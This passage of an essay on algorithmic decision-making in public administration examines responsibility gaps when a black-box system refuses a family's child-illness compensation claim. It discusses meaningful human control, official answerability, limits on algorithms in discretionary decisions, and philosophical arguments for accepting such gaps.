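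Auditing a system's overall performance is sensible for questions about error rates, but relying on it is risky for Parent A. The system could pass the audit, and its refusal of this family could still have no lawful ground. Caputo does want claimants to receive individual explanations, and a court would have to keep insisting on them, however good the audit.

His proposal depends on the cost of auditing growing more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If the two grow together, he accepts that the dossier will just be more paperwork and the proposal will have failed. That could happen quickly in a small municipality, which would need much the same expertise as a large one to check the same product. Municipalities that use the same system could share the work.

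### Control over a system and judgement about a child

An authority could have all these procedures and still be unsure whether people control the system. The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments supported it without a clear idea of what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions, and having a person in the loop is not enough to meet either.

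Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. Whether it does depends on what it would do if those reasons or facts were different. They give the example of a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but researchers discovered that it was relying on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

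Parent A's system may be relying on whether a diagnosis is missing, which, like the snow, is the wrong feature. Seriously ill children usually have a diagnosis, so the system can still do well on most files. Running it again on altered files would reveal this reliance even if nobody could follow the model's calculations, so a black box could in principle pass the tracking test.

But passing requires deciding whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention designers, legislators and policy-makers as well as users, and leave the choice to further moral argument. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. A system that followed a manager's wish to cut spending would be under somebody's control, but not in the way the Child's Act requires. If the relevant reasons are those in the law, a model frozen after its initial training would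 stop tracking them once the ministry changed its guidance.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and why others might hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot ought to find out before flying whether the system will let him do what he should in an emergency, and the engineers ought to make it possible for him to find out.

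Parent A's caseworker is in a worse position than the pilot, because she cannot inspect the system and has no say in whether to use it. Her manager does have a say, so responsibility may trace back to the manager. Meeting the two conditions can ensure that somebody controls the system, but not that anyone has judged whether this child's illness is serious.

### One person who answers, at fault or not

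A municipality could also decide in advance who will answer for its decisions, instead of looking for someone at fault afterwards. For example, it might print the name of its head of family services on every refusal and require her to respond to any complaint, whether or not she has done anything wrong.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers a philosophical basis for this, building on Kiener's view that people can be answerable without being at fault. Suppose an AI agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She could not have watched every message without losing the benefit of the agent. But under what the paper calls *strict moral answerability*, her role still requires her to explain and justify the instructions she gave and how she checked the results.

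The head of family services could similarly explain why she had approved the system, how often it was wrong and why she had allowed six minutes per file. That would be an improvement on the Houston school district, which could explain very little about its teachers' scores, but her account would cover only her own conduct.

She could answer Parent A's question if the role came with a duty to reopen the case. She or an experienced colleague would read the file without seeing the recommendation, then either pay the compensation or give their own grounds for refusing it. Parent A would then have genuine reasons, though for the new decision rather than the old one. Only families who asked would get a new decision. If 40 out of 400 did, the other 360 would still have refusals that perhaps nobody could explain.

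Whether such a role closes the moral gap depends partly on what one thinks responsibility is for. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of the debate depends on an older dispute about how much reactive attitudes such as resentment matter. If being responsible means being a fitting target of resentment, appointing an official to answer for everything changes little, since it would still be unfair to resent her for a harm she could not have prevented. If responsibility means owing other people reasons, the role can close the gap, but only when she has those reasons.

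Without them, the municipality has only found someone to apologise and perhaps to pay. An apology or payment can still be worth a lot to a family that has lost months of income. The state could also pay from a social insurance fund, without showing that any individual was liable. The Dutch government promised money to the parents it had wronged, and its ministers resigned, but no family learned from either step why it had come under suspicion.

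The role can also be unfair to the person who holds it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that legal responsibility without the relevant kind of control may be both unjust and hard to enforce in court. If the council orders a head of department to use a system she considers unsafe, she becomes a moral crumple zone despite her seniority. Baum, Kiener and colleagues insist that token oversight does not meet the obligation, and that the use of a system should be postponed if it cannot be properly overseen. The official who answers for the system therefore needs the power to switch it off.

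### Keeping black boxes out of discretionary decisions

A municipality could avoid many of these difficulties by not letting a black box recommend the outcomes of discretionary decisions. Green comes close to this position. He thinks an algorithm's role should depend on how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
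|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people; an algorithm only where research shows that it helps | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people; an algorithm only where research shows that it helps |

Under Green's scheme, an algorithm counts as trustworthy only if it passes rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness and the agency discloses its code, its training data and how it was developed. It would be hard to show that Parent A's system meets this standard, even if the supplier published everything, because borderline illnesses have no agreed right answers to test it against. If the system doesn't meet the standard, the scheme calls for caseworkers to decide without it.

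Banning a good system leads to more wrong decisions. In the invented example, the system was right in 900 files out of 1,000 and the official in 800, so a ban would mean 100 fewer correct decisions. This is a strong argument against a ban where people agree on what counts as correct, as they more or less do about whether a defendant turned up in court. The argument is weaker for serious illness, where there is no such agreement.

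The delay is easier to see. Suppose a proper assessment takes an hour and approving a recommendation takes six minutes. A thousand files would then take 1,000 hours instead of 100. If the municipality has 100 hours available each month, clearing them would take ten months instead of one, and families entitled to compensation would wait longer for it.

Most of that delay would also occur with the black box if the caseworker formed her own view before looking at the recommendation, because she would need the same hour. The municipality saved 54 minutes a file by having nobody assess the child, and it would lose some of that saving if a caseworker did.

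A narrower ban, along the lines Sales suggests, would lose less, because software could still find the hospital stays for the caseworker without recommending a result.

Another compromise would be to let the system approve claims but never refuse them. Danish law does not require an authority to give reasons for a decision that grants an applicant everything they asked for. If the system approved 600 of the 1,000 files, the same 100 hours would give caseworkers 15 minutes for each of the remaining 400. But parents do not appeal against mistaken approvals, and the municipality would need a legal basis for automated decisions that use health data. Caseworkers would also know that the system had not approved any of the files they received, which amounts to a recommendation to refuse them. The municipality could reduce this effect by mixing in some files that the system would have approved, but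 reviewing them would use up some of the time saved.

### Leaving the gap open

All these remedies are based on the assumption that a responsibility gap is something to avoid. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring question this with a case very close to Parent A's. A government has to choose between human officials and an AI system to decide who qualifies for financial help. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes, but nobody would be fully responsible for the system's. They argue that this gap gives the government one reason to choose the system.

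They argue that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. It can bring punishment, blame and guilt, and, following the philosopher Victor Tadros, they think it also makes a person's life go worse in itself. They give the example of a parent who is told that their daughter, Anna, and another girl, Dora, are in hospital after a fight in which one attacked and the other defended herself. The parent would hope that Anna was not the attacker, even if nobody would ever find out. A government can spare its officials this harm by giving the decisions to a machine.

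One might object that officials would also lose the good of being responsible for correct decisions. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring reply that responsibility for wrong decisions may count for more, and that the balance can favour the machine even if both count equally. In their example, responsibility for a right decision is worth 10 points and responsibility for a wrong one −10. Officials who are right only 40% of the time average −2 points a decision, while the machine scores zero because nobody is responsible for what it does.

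The same arithmetic can support keeping officials. An official who is right 80% of the time averages +6, so the machine would do better only if a wrong decision counted more than four times as much as a right one. That weighting might be plausible for an official who turns people down out of racial prejudice. But most mistakes about borderline illnesses are honest, and it is hard to see why an honest mistake should weigh so heavily on the life of the person who made it.

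*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, by John Danaher, defends some gaps on different grounds. A *tragic choice*, in his sense, is one in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. People can pretend such a choice is easy, or accept responsibility and live with the distress. They can also delegate it, but a human delegate then bears the burden. A machine does not suffer, so Danaher thinks delegating to one can be better, provided people stop insisting that somebody must be responsible for the result.

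He limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that deal with the competing considerations, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions. He recognises that officials could call an ordinary decision tragic to escape blame. To prevent this, he wants them to discuss openly, before they delegate, whether the choice really is tragic.

Parent A's claim would probably fail that test. The municipality must pay if the statutory conditions hold, and the caseworker is not choosing between this child and another. Danaher's argument fits the caseworkers in St Louis better, because they had only a few transitional housing places for many homeless households.

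The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision remain responsible for it. In his view, hospital managers who let a machine divide up their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that choosing to delegate can be blameless even when the choice delegated is tragic, much as two farmers who quarrel over a field can reasonably leave the matter to an arbitrator. This may be a fair defence of the managers, but it doesn't explain to a patient why the money went elsewhere.

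The arguments for accepting gaps are mainly about the burden on the people who bear responsibility, while Parent A's claim is about the families affected by the decisions. Even if officials and the system make equally many mistakes, families may be worse off with the system because they cannot tell which refusals to challenge. Suppose each would wrongly refuse 100 families. If officials' reasons help 40 of those families win on appeal, and only ten win without reasons, 60 remain wrongly refused with officials and 90 with the system.

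An authority can also reduce the harm to officials while still requiring an official to explain each refusal to the family affected. It can stop punishing honest mistakes, share hard cases among colleagues and pay compensation without finding anyone at fault. This would address much of Munch, Mainz and Bjerring's concern about sanctions and guilt, but not their claim that responsibility for wrongdoing is bad in itself.

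Danaher's argument is harder to answer this way, because he thinks that for some tragic choices nobody should have to take responsibility, and that an opaque system may even help. But if two households have equally strong claims to the last place, the authority could draw lots, an option he also discusses. It could then tell the losing household the whole truth, that its claim was as good as the other's and it was unlucky. If a black box decides instead, the losing household cannot know whether it was unlucky, had the weaker claim, or lost points for something the law forbids the authority to consider.
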